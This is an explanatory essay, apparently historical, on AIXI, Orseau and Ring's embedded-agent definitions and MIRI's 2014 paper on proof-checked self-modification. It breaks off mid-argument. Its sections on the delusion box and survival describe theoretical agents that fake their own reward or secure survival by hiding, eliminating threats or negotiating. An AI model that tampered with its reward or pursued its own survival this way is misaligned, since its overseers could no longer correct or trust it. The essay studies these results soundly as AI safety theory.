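# Why formal work on embedded universal agents and MIRI's work on embedded agency developed apart

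## AIXI, the agent outside its world, and the two research groups

Marcus Hutter introduced universal AI, a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent, in 2000. Its central object is AIXI, an agent he designed to cope with any environment that a computer program can describe. Unlike any real robot or software, AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, where nothing can read its memory, change its program or destroy it. An embedded agent is part of its world, and embedded agency is the study of how such an agent could reason and choose.

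Two groups took up that study. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who worked in Hutter's tradition, published an equation for an agent inside its world in 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that works on the safety of advanced AI, studied the same subject in technical reports, forum posts and a 2018 survey. MIRI interviewed Orseau in 2013 and based a 2014 paper on his and Ring's definition, and people from both groups published together in 2016. Even so, the two lines of work developed mostly apart, and the question is why their contact led to so little.

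### The loop and the equation

AIXI acts in a loop. In cycle $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$, say the movement of a limb. The environment sends back an observation $o_k$, say a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. (An observation and its reward together make up a percept, $e_k$.) Rewards can be rare: in chess, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The loop runs until cycle $m$, the end of the agent's lifetime, and the agent's only aim is a large total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole rule for choosing an action in one line. With $a_{1:m}$ short for all the actions from the first cycle to the last, and $e_{1:m}$ for all the percepts, it comes to this:

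$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Bigl[\, \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Bigr] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) \,=\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is one hypothesis about the environment. Given the actions $a_{1:m}$, it prints the observations and rewards that those actions would bring. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that print exactly the observations and rewards in question. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that get the past wrong. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$, and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the chance of producing $q$ by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight.

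The square bracket contains the rewards from now to the end of the agent's life. To its left, maxima and sums alternate. The agent takes a maximum over its own possible actions and averages over the environment's possible responses, which it can't choose, using a sum. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the best action rather than its value.

As a toy example, suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 once scaled to add up to 1 (the scaling changes no decision). AIXI has one cycle to go and can move left or right. If the 3-bit program is true, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. If the 5-bit program is true, left gives 0 and right gives 3. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the reward of 3 were raised to 5, the expected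 reward for right would be 1.0, and AIXI would go right even though the 5-bit program is less likely to be true.

The alternation of maxima and sums starts to matter when two cycles remain. Going left first shows which program is true, because a reward of 1 rules out the longer program and a reward of 0 rules out the shorter one. The agent makes its second choice with that knowledge, so it collects 1 + 1 if the short program is true and 0 + 3 if the long one is, which averages to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. Going right first averages 2.0. The best plan fixed in advance, left twice, averages only 1.6. The order of the operations makes the agent explore whenever the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward given up to get it, even though the equation has no term for curiosity.

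The weighting by program length is older than AIXI. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 for predicting sequences: the probability of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}.$$

This is the universal distribution, and it predicts very well. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite the standard bound for data from a computable source. If a predictor that knows the source makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$. AIXI uses a variant that takes actions as inputs and assigns probabilities to percepts given those actions, but not to the actions themselves. AIXI therefore has no beliefs about what it will do, a gap that recurs in almost every later attempt to put it inside a world.

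Averaged over all computable environments with these weights, no agent collects more expected reward than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses this guarantee as the basis for a formal definition of machine intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, on which AIXI ranks highest by definition. The guarantee is somewhat circular, since it measures AIXI by the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions. The weights can also be bad. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the "dogmatic prior", which Leike and Hutter constructed in another 2015 paper. An agent with this prior starts out strongly convinced that any departure from some arbitrary course of action will bring zero reward forever. It may then never depart from that course, and never find out that it was wrong.

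### Why AIXI has no place in its own world

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) conceded that AIXI's major drawback is that no program can compute it. Computing its innermost sum requires knowing which programs print the required percepts. Some programs run forever without printing their next symbol, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

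Incomputability comes in degrees. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, even if the program never signals that it has settled. In 2012 Hutter still placed AIXI in this milder class, but in 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI in its default form falls outside it, for two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, a program can refine its estimates of both for ever without establishing that they are equal, so its choice may keep flipping. Second, the usual definition of value for agents with an infinite lifetime conditions on surviving for ever. An agent that accepts an action within a small margin of the best, and that uses a different, recursive definition of value, is limit-computable again. Leike and Hutter considered this important because they thought an ideal that nobody can even approximate would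 be useless as a guide to practical research.

Every environment on AIXI's list, by contrast, is a program. No world containing AIXI is on the list, because such a world would have to compute AIXI, which no program can do. This mismatch is a large part of what Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mean when they call AIXI "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency*, the paper version of MIRI's 2018 survey. The agent is a different kind of thing from its environment, which is computationally weaker, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him.

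Incomputability is only part of the problem, though. Hutter reports that a computable approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses, and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It runs on an ordinary computer but is still dualistic, because it models the game as something that receives moves from outside and cannot affect whatever chooses them. This is true of Pac-Man, since nothing in the maze can affect the processor.

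Orseau made much the same distinction in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He pointed out that even a traditional agent can foresee the damage from a falling anvil if its body, including its sensors, counts as part of the environment. It can predict that it will receive no more observations or rewards and be unable to act. The traditional picture holds as long as the skull is unbreakable and the brain does not age and is immune to drugs and heat. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may compute something other than what it assumes it will compute. The conditions are hard to maintain for software because source code is easier to alter than a brain, and Orseau expected advanced AI systems to face an enormous number of attempts to alter their code.

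The mismatch also breaks realizability, the assumption behind much of learning theory that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, with a weight above zero. Leike and Hutter write that Bayesian agents, which learn by reweighting a fixed list of hypotheses, typically function well only if this assumption holds. They regard it as a weak assumption for AIXI because its list is so long. Demski and Garrabrant set out an argument that, even when realizability fails, the agent's predictions do nearly as well as those of any program on the list. Its total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of a 3-bit program, for example, by at most 3. However, all the known results about AIXI's actions assume realizability. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete description of that world, let alone a list of alternatives.

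### What makes an agent embedded

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, he never has to think about himself, and AIXI is a good theory of how he works. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Nobody has an equation for Emmy that is as satisfying as AIXI is for Alexei. The authors define agents like her by four properties:

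- They have no well-defined input and output channels. Emmy's choice is one more fact about the environment, so it is unclear what it would mean to compare it with the choices she doesn't make.
- They are smaller than their environment and cannot store even one exact model of it.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves, which raises the question of how to make sure that a change is really an improvement and leaves their goals intact.
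- They consist of the same kind of parts as the rest of the environment. Parts can break, and some of them can begin to work towards ends of their own.

The four overlap, as Demski and Garrabrant stress. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, so it may not be obvious which outputs are the agent's own. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) used "embedded" for something close to this. In that paper, the agent shares its memory with the environment, which can rewrite that memory and also runs the agent's computations.

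### The two groups

The universal-AI researchers never formed a single laboratory. Hutter, in *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, dates his research at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, from 2000; he later became a professor at the Australian National University in Canberra. His doctoral student Shane Legg turned AIXI into a measure of intelligence in a 2008 thesis at the University of Lugano. Ring was also at IDSIA. Orseau taught at AgroParisTech in Paris, and by 2013 he was finishing a paper with Hutter and Tor Lattimore on agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. By then he and Ring had won two prizes at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, one for the best idea of 2012. Work on the theory continued for years in Canberra, where Catt wrote a doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), under Hutter and Joel Veness. These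 researchers shared a notation and a habit of starting from the AIXI equation and altering it.

Under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), MIRI employed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a very capable AI might pursue the wrong goals. Its mathematical programme became known as agent foundations, research on the basic concepts of agency, belief and choice for the sake of AI safety. Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant did much of the work. They wrote technical reports and argued on web forums, above all LessWrong, where people outside MIRI joined in. AIXI was familiar there, and even a critical LessWrong post, *The Problem with AIXI*, credits Hutter's agent with adding rigour and precision to the discussion of general AI. Demski and Garrabrant admit to using AIXI as a foil, but they also take it as a model of the kind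 of understanding they want.

The two groups were in contact from early on. In April 2002 Hutter announced his theory on a mailing list and asked for discussion, and Wei Dai replied (*Re: decision theory papers*, 2002). Dai later devised updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that MIRI drew on heavily. Hutter's 2012 review mentions that SIAI had given an award to the intelligence measure built on AIXI. In 2013 MIRI asked Orseau to explain what was wrong with "naive Cartesian dualism", and he answered at length. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), announcing a working paper by Fallenstein and Soares, described Orseau and Ring's framework as a better fit for the real world than the traditional one.

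Neither ignorance of each other's work nor simple loyalty to their own side, then, can explain why the two groups worked apart. When Wyeth and Hutter reviewed the attempts to embed AIXI in 2025, they called MIRI's version of the agent excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They wrote that they were not convinced Orseau and Ring's definition, which came out of Hutter's own tradition, was a useful theory of intelligence.

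## Orseau and Ring's definition of an agent computed by its environment

In four papers for the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Orseau and Ring gave AIXI's environment more and more power over the agent, which led them to the definition that Wyeth and Hutter doubted. In 2011 they let the environment read the agent's program and then rewrite it. In 2012 they let it alter the agent's memory, and in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* they also had it do all of the agent's computing. That paper gives the definition but hardly any results, and most of what they found about how such agents behave is in the other three papers.

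### Agents that can rewrite or deceive themselves

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, started from an agent like AIXI that can change its own program. Its environment can read the program but can't write to it. They used a thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, to ask whether such agents would change themselves to their own detriment. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little and can't do anything about it. AIXI never faces this choice, because nothing it does can affect its own ability to choose. Orseau and Ring called agents that can lose this ability mortal.

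Five years later, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt et al. (2016) gave an exact condition for when an agent's ability to modify itself does no harm. The agent must anticipate the consequences of the change and judge the future by its current utility function, not the one it would have afterwards.

Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave the agent a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, a command to the world and a small program that the box runs on every observation before the agent receives it. The program initially passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any real-world way an agent could alter its own observations, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

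Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan the same way as AIXI and differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look.

- The reinforcement-learning agent, which values reward, programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations match its goal, and it prefers to get there soon. It has the box display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.
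- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for every observation it predicts correctly, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The output of its own program teaches it nothing about the world behind the box, so it has no lasting use for the box.

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability $p$ to the existence of a box and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ from ignoring the box if it exists. Using the box yields an expected reward of at least $p$. Ignoring it yields at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which assumes that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two-thirds when $\bar r = 0.5$.

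This agent fakes only its reward and can leave the rest of its observations intact. Ring and Orseau compared it to a drug user who keeps the capacity to reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive the world.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's program, although an infinitely fast machine outside the environment still runs it. An agent that can give itself full reward forever can now lose that reward only if its program is changed. Ring and Orseau worked this out for a special case with two possible programs, which were the original agent and a "simpleton" that sets the box to show 0. The optimal agent then receives a reward of 1 at exactly the steps when its program is intact. An agent whose only task is to survive has the same utility function, so the two behave identically.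 A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau listed hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to get one.

Survival alone is a poor goal for a learning agent. Ring and Orseau described an environment that deletes the survival agent for one step and then restores it whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never tries the action again, even if the action no longer leads to deletion and has become useful.

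Orseau and Ring labelled their claims "statements" and supported them with "arguments", because many fell short of being theorems with proofs. For example, reward-seeking and survival match exactly only for an agent that already knows its environment. From these arguments, they suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an AGI. Orseau explained the intuition to MIRI in 2013. Such an agent can't plant new knowledge in its environment, because it already knows whatever it would plant. He also acknowledged that the 2011 version works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television for ever. His paper with Lattimore and Hutter was meant to fix this. The AGI Conference gave the two 2011 papers its Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize, worth $1,000.

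### Memories that the environment can forge

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's memory but not its program. At every step the environment supplies the agent's whole record of the past, which may be false. They asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could notice a false record.

The agent's only test is to run its own program on the remembered observations and compare the results with the remembered actions. A mismatch proves that the record is false, but a match doesn't prove that it is true. For example, the environment can let the agent act normally for ten steps, delete the last five from the record, change the last observation that remains, and repeat this forever. The record passes the test because the agent would have taken every action in it, yet the number of forgeries grows in proportion to time.

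A trustworthy clock defeats this trick, because it reveals that the record is too short. Even with a clock, reinforcement-learning and prediction-seeking agents remain easy to fool, since in some environments their behaviour becomes predictable. The environment can then compute what the agent would have done if it had always seen 0 and if it had always seen 1, and swap the two records at every step. Orseau and Ring argued that a knowledge-seeking agent with a clock escapes after a finite number of forgeries. If its actions were predictable, it would never try some actions and so would never learn what they do. They added that they hadn't ruled out some simple transformation that turns a true record into a false one that still passes the test.

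Orseau and Ring proved that an agent with an insecure memory sometimes has to act at random to do well. In their example, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps and records the agent's second action. From then on, whenever the agent repeats that action, the environment resets the memory again and gives no reward. Any other action earns a reward of 1. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it repeats the action forever and earns 0. An agent that tosses a coin between two actions earns 1/2 per step on average. AIXI is deterministic, but this doesn't reduce its reward in its own setting, where nothing can alter its memory.

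An agent that takes the possibility of forgery into account runs into a regress. To choose an action now, it has to predict what it will do at the next step. By then it may have no reliable record of the present, and it will have to work out what it would have done in every possible past, including this one. Each calculation needs the result of the other. Orseau and Ring escaped by treating all earlier sequences of actions as equally likely, which gives the following probability for a memory $m$:

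$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) \;=\; \sum_{t,\; a_{1:t},\; q \;:\; q(a_{1:t})_t \,=\, m} w_q\, \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|A|^t}$$

The sum includes every environment $q$, time $t$ and sequence of actions $a_{1:t}$ that would put $m$ into the agent's memory at time $t$. Each environment has a prior weight $w_q$, and dividing by $|A|^t$, the number of action sequences of length $t$, spreads that weight evenly over the sequences. The agent doesn't know what time it is, so each time also needs a weight. Equal weights for infinitely many times would add up to infinity, so $\gamma_t$ gives more weight to early steps ($\Gamma$ is the sum of all the $\gamma_t$). Other weightings with a finite total would also work, and Orseau and Ring suspected that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

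### Scoring programs instead of choosing actions

All three companion papers take an agent of a known type and ask what it would do. In the 2012 definition Orseau and Ring asked which agent is best, and they began with an answer that Legg had already given for the traditional setting. Legg scored a policy, the rule or program by which an agent chooses what to do, by the reward it can expect:

$$V(\pi, ao_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid ao_{<t}) \sum_{o_t} \xi(o_t \mid ao_{<t}\,a_t)\,\bigl[\, r_t + V(\pi, ao_{1:t}) \,\bigr]$$

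Here $ao_{<t}$ is the history of actions and observations before step $t$. The policy $\pi$ selects each action with some probability. The mixture $\xi$ contains all the environments, with more weight on simple ones, and gives the probability of each observation after the action. The bracket adds the reward at this step to the value of what comes later. A policy's intelligence is its value at the start, when the history is empty. Unlike AIXI's equation, this one contains no maxima, because it evaluates any given policy.

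Legg's measure doesn't account for how much computation an agent needs. AIXI gets the highest score, but as Orseau and Ring remarked, an actual agent built that way would compute forever and never act. They therefore turned to bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell had defined in 1995. Russell fixed a particular machine and considered only the programs that can run on it. At each step, say every hundredth of a second, the program gets a slice of computing time. If it hasn't finished, the machine outputs a default action and the program resumes at the next step. If a program needs an hour to find the perfect move, the machine outputs about 360,000 default actions in the meantime, and each one that does harm lowers the program's score. The best agent is the program that scores highest on that machine.

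Orseau and Ring merged the two ideas in an agent with $\tilde t$ computing steps per cycle and $\tilde l$ bits of memory. Within those limits, it outputs both an action and the program it will use in the next cycle. They also replaced the reward with a utility $u$ that assigns each history a value between 0 and 1, and gave the steps weights $\gamma_t$ that sum to 1. For the environment, they used $\rho$, a universal distribution that they proposed to bias with everything people already know about the real world.

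This definition is incomputable, but the agent it selects is computable because it must run within fixed limits of time and memory. That is an advantage over AIXI, which is incomputable. The combined agent is still dualistic because, although it can rewrite itself, the environment receives only its actions and cannot read or change its program.

### Moving the agent into the environment

The space-embedded agent gives up this protection. At each step its current policy $\pi_t$ proposes a successor, $\pi'_t$. The environment receives the proposal and determines what the agent's next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, will really be. It may adopt the proposal, alter a few bits or erase everything. Its value is

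$$V(\pi_t, \pi\pi'_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})\,\bigl[\, \gamma_t\, u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, \pi\pi'_{1:t}) \,\bigr]$$

The agent and environment share a stretch of memory instead of exchanging separate action and observation symbols. What the agent writes there can serve as an action, and what the environment writes can serve as an observation. Such an agent can in principle predict that its engineers will install a new sensor or better code, because the engineers are part of the environment. AIXI can't represent such an event, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement.

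An environment that contains the agent's code can also give different rewards to agents that act alike. In the traditional setting it can't, because rewards depend on the agent only through its actions. Orseau and Ring pointed out that, for any reward-seeking agent, there is now an environment that gives this one agent a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1. This environment is contrived, but its existence means that no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically (in the long run) as good as every other agent in all environments, so none can be best everywhere. An agent can still be best on average, once somebody has decided how much weight each environment deserves, and the final definition requires only this.

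Up to this point a separate machine with unlimited power still runs the agent's program. In the last step Orseau and Ring removed the machine. In the equation above, the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ describes what the agent does with its current policy. If the environment performs that computation too, the factor becomes one more probability under $\rho$. The agent's half of the cycle and the environment's half are then two consecutive moves by the same environment, and the authors merged them into one:

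$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\, \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \,\bigr]$$

This is the definition of space-time embedded intelligence. $\pi_1$ is the bit pattern that somebody writes into the world at the start, and $\pi_t$ is what the environment has turned it into by step $t$. The left half of the formula selects the highest-value starting pattern of at most $\tilde l$ bits.

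The definition no longer includes the time limit $\tilde t$, because the environment now determines how much computation the agent gets. An agent may even act to improve the hardware it runs on. The definition still needs the length limit, because without it the best starting program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpreted this limit as the number of bits programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only to the first step, and afterwards the agent can grow as far as the environment allows.

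AIXI's equation has a maximum for every remaining cycle of the agent's life, because AIXI chooses again each time. This one has a single maximum, at the start. Orseau and Ring drew the consequence themselves: the only genuine choice belongs to whoever writes $\pi_1$, and everything the agent "decides" later is the environment working through the bits it was given. (The programmers are part of the environment as well, so even their choice follows from how the world began.)

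### The heart and its guard

Orseau and Ring illustrated the definition with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The programmers fill a square of $\tilde l$ cells with any pattern, and the cells around it can be in any state. Some part of the pattern is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest, and if the square is large enough, that pattern may have to detect gliders, learn where they come from and avoid them.

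Nothing in the pattern has to represent this utility function. The people who evaluate the agent decide that the heart counts. The agent's boundary can also blur once the automaton starts running, because the heart may drift away from its original cells. After the start, $\pi_t$ is just the part of the world that utility depends on. That part could be the whole grid, for instance if utility were the total number of live cells.

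The Game of Life is too complicated for a calculation by hand, but a two-bit agent isn't. Its first bit is the heart and its second is a guard. Utility is 1 at every step at which the heart bit is 1, and the weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. If the guard is set, the heart survives to the next step, and the guard then fails with probability 1/2. If the guard isn't set, the environment erases the heart, and nothing restores it. The score of a starting pattern is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t})$. The first few steps for the pattern 11, with both bits set, are these:

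| Step | Weight | Chance that the heart is 1 | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |

From step 3 on, each contribution is a quarter of the one before, so everything after the first step adds up to 1/3 and the total is 5/6. The pattern 10 has a heart but no guard, so it scores 1/2 at the first step and nothing afterwards. The patterns 01 and 00 start without a heart and score 0. The optimal two-bit agent is therefore 11. (Taken literally, $V(\pi_1)$ starts counting at step 2, which lowers the scores of 11 and 10 to 1/3 and 0, but 11 still scores highest.) If the length limit were one bit and the guard started at 0, the best the programmers could do would be a heart alone, which scores 1/2.

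The best choice of agent depends on how the world treats hearts and guards. Suppose the programmers also think it possible that a set guard causes the erasure, while an unguarded heart survives forever. In such a world 10 scores 1 and 11 scores only 1/2. If they assign probability $w$ to the original world, 11 has an expected score of $1/2 + w/3$ and 10 has $1 - w/2$, so the guard is worth having only if $w$ is above 3/5. The equation selects an agent using beliefs about the world that someone has to supply.

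### Self-reference

An embedded agent changes its environment slightly whenever it computes, so to predict all the consequences of its actions, it would also have to predict the effects of making that prediction. Orseau and Ring wrote that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". They compute the value of every possible agent under the environment's constraints and select the agent with the highest value. The selected agent reasons about itself only as far as doing so is useful in its environment.

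The regress in *Memory Issues* arose because Orseau and Ring asked what the agent should conclude from inside the world, with only its memory to go on. Someone applying their final definition stands outside the world, considers all the agents and all their futures at once, and doesn't rely on any agent's reasoning. Orseau and Ring are right that self-reference causes no trouble here. The two-bit agent 11, for example, is optimal in its world even though it doesn't reason at all.

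However, the definition does not describe how a good agent works. AIXI's equation provides both a standard of performance and a procedure for choosing actions, though an impractical one, while the equation for $\pi^*$ provides only a standard. Anyone who wants to know how a program smaller than its world should predict that world, or evaluate a proposed change to itself, has to solve the equation first and then study the solution.

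The framework allows some questions that the traditional one excludes. A traditional agent exists from the first step, whereas here one can ask which environments were most likely to produce a given intelligent pattern of bits, where an agent ends and its environment begins, or what it means for an agent to die. Orseau and Ring raised these questions but did not try to answer them.

### What the authors claimed for it

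Orseau and Ring wanted a solvable equation whose solution would run on a real computer as a generally intelligent agent. They wrote that their definition "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build an AGI in our world. The definition fits those people in one sense, since they write some initial code, the world runs and changes it, and they hope for a good outcome. But it also fits people who design a thermostat. Only the content of $\rho$ and $u$ could make it specific to AGI, and Orseau and Ring left both open.

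Orseau and Ring acknowledged that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, the universe we live in, but noted that it allows intelligent patterns to last for long periods, partly because skulls protect them. They also said they were not naive about how hard the equation would be to solve. They granted that for narrow AI, which performs one kind of task, the framework could be a step back from Russell's, because it hides the loop of action and observation and makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about. They thought this was an acceptable trade-off for a theory in which agents can die.

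In a 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau restated the definition without symbols and answered two objections to it. Given a realistic environment and a block of memory on some computer or robot in it, the problem is to find the initial setting of the bits that leads to the best expected future. Some people, he reported, found this too general because the block of bits needn't be on a computer. They also felt that it lost the essence of agency, which they took to be dealing with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that inputs and outputs don't single out agents either, since a stone fits the traditional framework as something that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output. He added that an AGI might copy itself and spread over many computers and robots, and nobody could then say which inputs and outputs belonged to a single entity.

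The reply about stones shows that the old framework is too general as well, but it doesn't make the new one more specific. The reply about copies is stronger because software can spread this way, which is hard to describe in a theory that needs one fixed boundary around the agent.

Others objected that the framework was too difficult to use. Orseau answered that he and Ring had aimed for a framework closer to the real world, not for easy theorems or simple algorithms, and that anyone who found it hard should "blame the real world". He believed there were still interesting things to do with it. At the least, he said, it would remind people that the real world differs from textbook simplifications, although this probably mattered little for applied machine learning.

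That is a modest use for an equation that he and Ring had presented a year earlier as the exact goal of their field. The equation also didn't match the kind of work Orseau said he preferred when asked about rival approaches to AGI in the same interview. He favored simple, general designs with a proof of convergence or of some other important property, because a proof gives confidence that the design will work for more than a few days. The knowledge-seeking agent had such a proof, but the only formal result for space-time embedded intelligence was the negative one about reward-seeking agents.

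Orseau was also sceptical of systems that have to prove theorems about themselves. He liked the design of the Gödel machine but thought that it wasn't formalised sufficiently and that its search for proofs made it hopelessly slow. Levin search, which runs candidate programs until one produces the desired output, already takes exponential time and isn't really practical. By his rough estimate, adding a proof search to every candidate would make the time doubly exponential. He would have preferred the machine to use a model of the world to simulate the future up to some horizon, which he said begins to look like an approximation of AIXI. But Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, used a model similar to his and Ring's for agents that approve a change to themselves only after finding a proof.

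## MIRI's 2014 paper on self-improving agents, which built on Orseau and Ring

Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could decide whether to replace itself with an improved version. AIXI doesn't help here, because its equation assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action for as long as it lives. An agent that uses Orseau and Ring's definition has to predict how its future versions will behave, just as it predicts anything else in the world. It can then evaluate a complete change of architecture in the same way as a decision to leave its code alone.

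The paper restates the 2012 definition, changing only the interpretation of the length limit on the starting policy. Orseau and Ring took the limit to be the number of bits that programmers are willing to write, while Fallenstein and Soares take it to be the number that fits on the machine that first runs the agent.

Orseau and Ring had said that their equation describes the goal of people who write an AGI's first code. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that an AGI about to replace its own code is in the same position, so the equation also describes that AGI's goal.

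This small extension brings back the self-reference that Orseau and Ring avoided by comparing agents from outside the world. An agent choosing its successor is inside the world, and the successor it has to evaluate may reason exactly as the agent does, or better.

### One observation, one action

To prove anything about this situation, Fallenstein and Soares dropped most of the equation. Their agent makes a single observation $o$ and takes a single action $a$, each from a finite set, so a policy is a table with one action for every possible observation. The action includes both the agent's outward behaviour, such as a command to a robot arm, and its complete internal state afterwards. Self-modification needs no special treatment, because keeping the old code is a choice of internal state like any other.

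The function $EU(o,a)$ gives the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of each action after each observation. It replaces the environment $\rho$, the utility $u$ and the weights $\gamma_t$ of the 2012 equation, and it contains nearly everything the agent believes about its environment. The agent never calculates the function and has only a definition of it in the language of set theory. That is enough for proofs, just as one can prove that the larger of two unknown numbers is at least as large as their average.

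Fallenstein and Soares called their design a suggester-verifier. The agent has a fallback policy $\pi_{fb}$, which could be to do nothing, and a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose another action, but only together with a proof of

$$EU(o,a) \;\ge\; EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

in some formal theory $T$, for example ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it uses the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares had in mind Ben Goertzel's description of a safe AGI as "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback is responsible for the second half of that phrase and the suggester for the first. The goal has changed since 2012, though. Orseau and Ring's equation selects the best agent, whereas this design only promises to do no worse than its fallback.

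### The proof that a rewrite is safe

Suppose the suggester proposes an action that installs a successor with policy $\pi'$. The successor is another suggester-verifier, perhaps with a better suggester and a new fallback. The value of installing it is

$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

where $P'(o')$ is the probability that the successor will observe $o'$, and $EU'$ is the expected utility from then on. The star stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which the successor's behaviour no longer consists of observing and acting. $EU'_*$ is what that outcome is worth.

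Suppose a breakdown has probability 0.1 and is worth 0, and the successor's fallback is worth 0.6 whatever the successor observes. Installing the successor and then using its fallback is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the old fallback is worth 0.5, the rewrite looks safe. The agent can't predict what its successor will do, but it doesn't seem to need to, because the successor will depart from its fallback only after checking a proof that the departure is at least as good. The rewrite should therefore be worth at least 0.54.

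Programmers could use the same argument to justify building the first agent. The agent has to carry it out inside $T$, and most of it goes through. The model assumes that $T$ can prove the comparison between the two fallbacks. By inspecting the successor's source code, the agent can also prove that the successor will either use its fallback or have a valid proof that its action is at least as good. It then has to get from "there is a proof that this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good". For that, $T$ needs the following principle for every relevant statement $\varphi$, where $T'$ is the successor's theory and the box means "is provable in":

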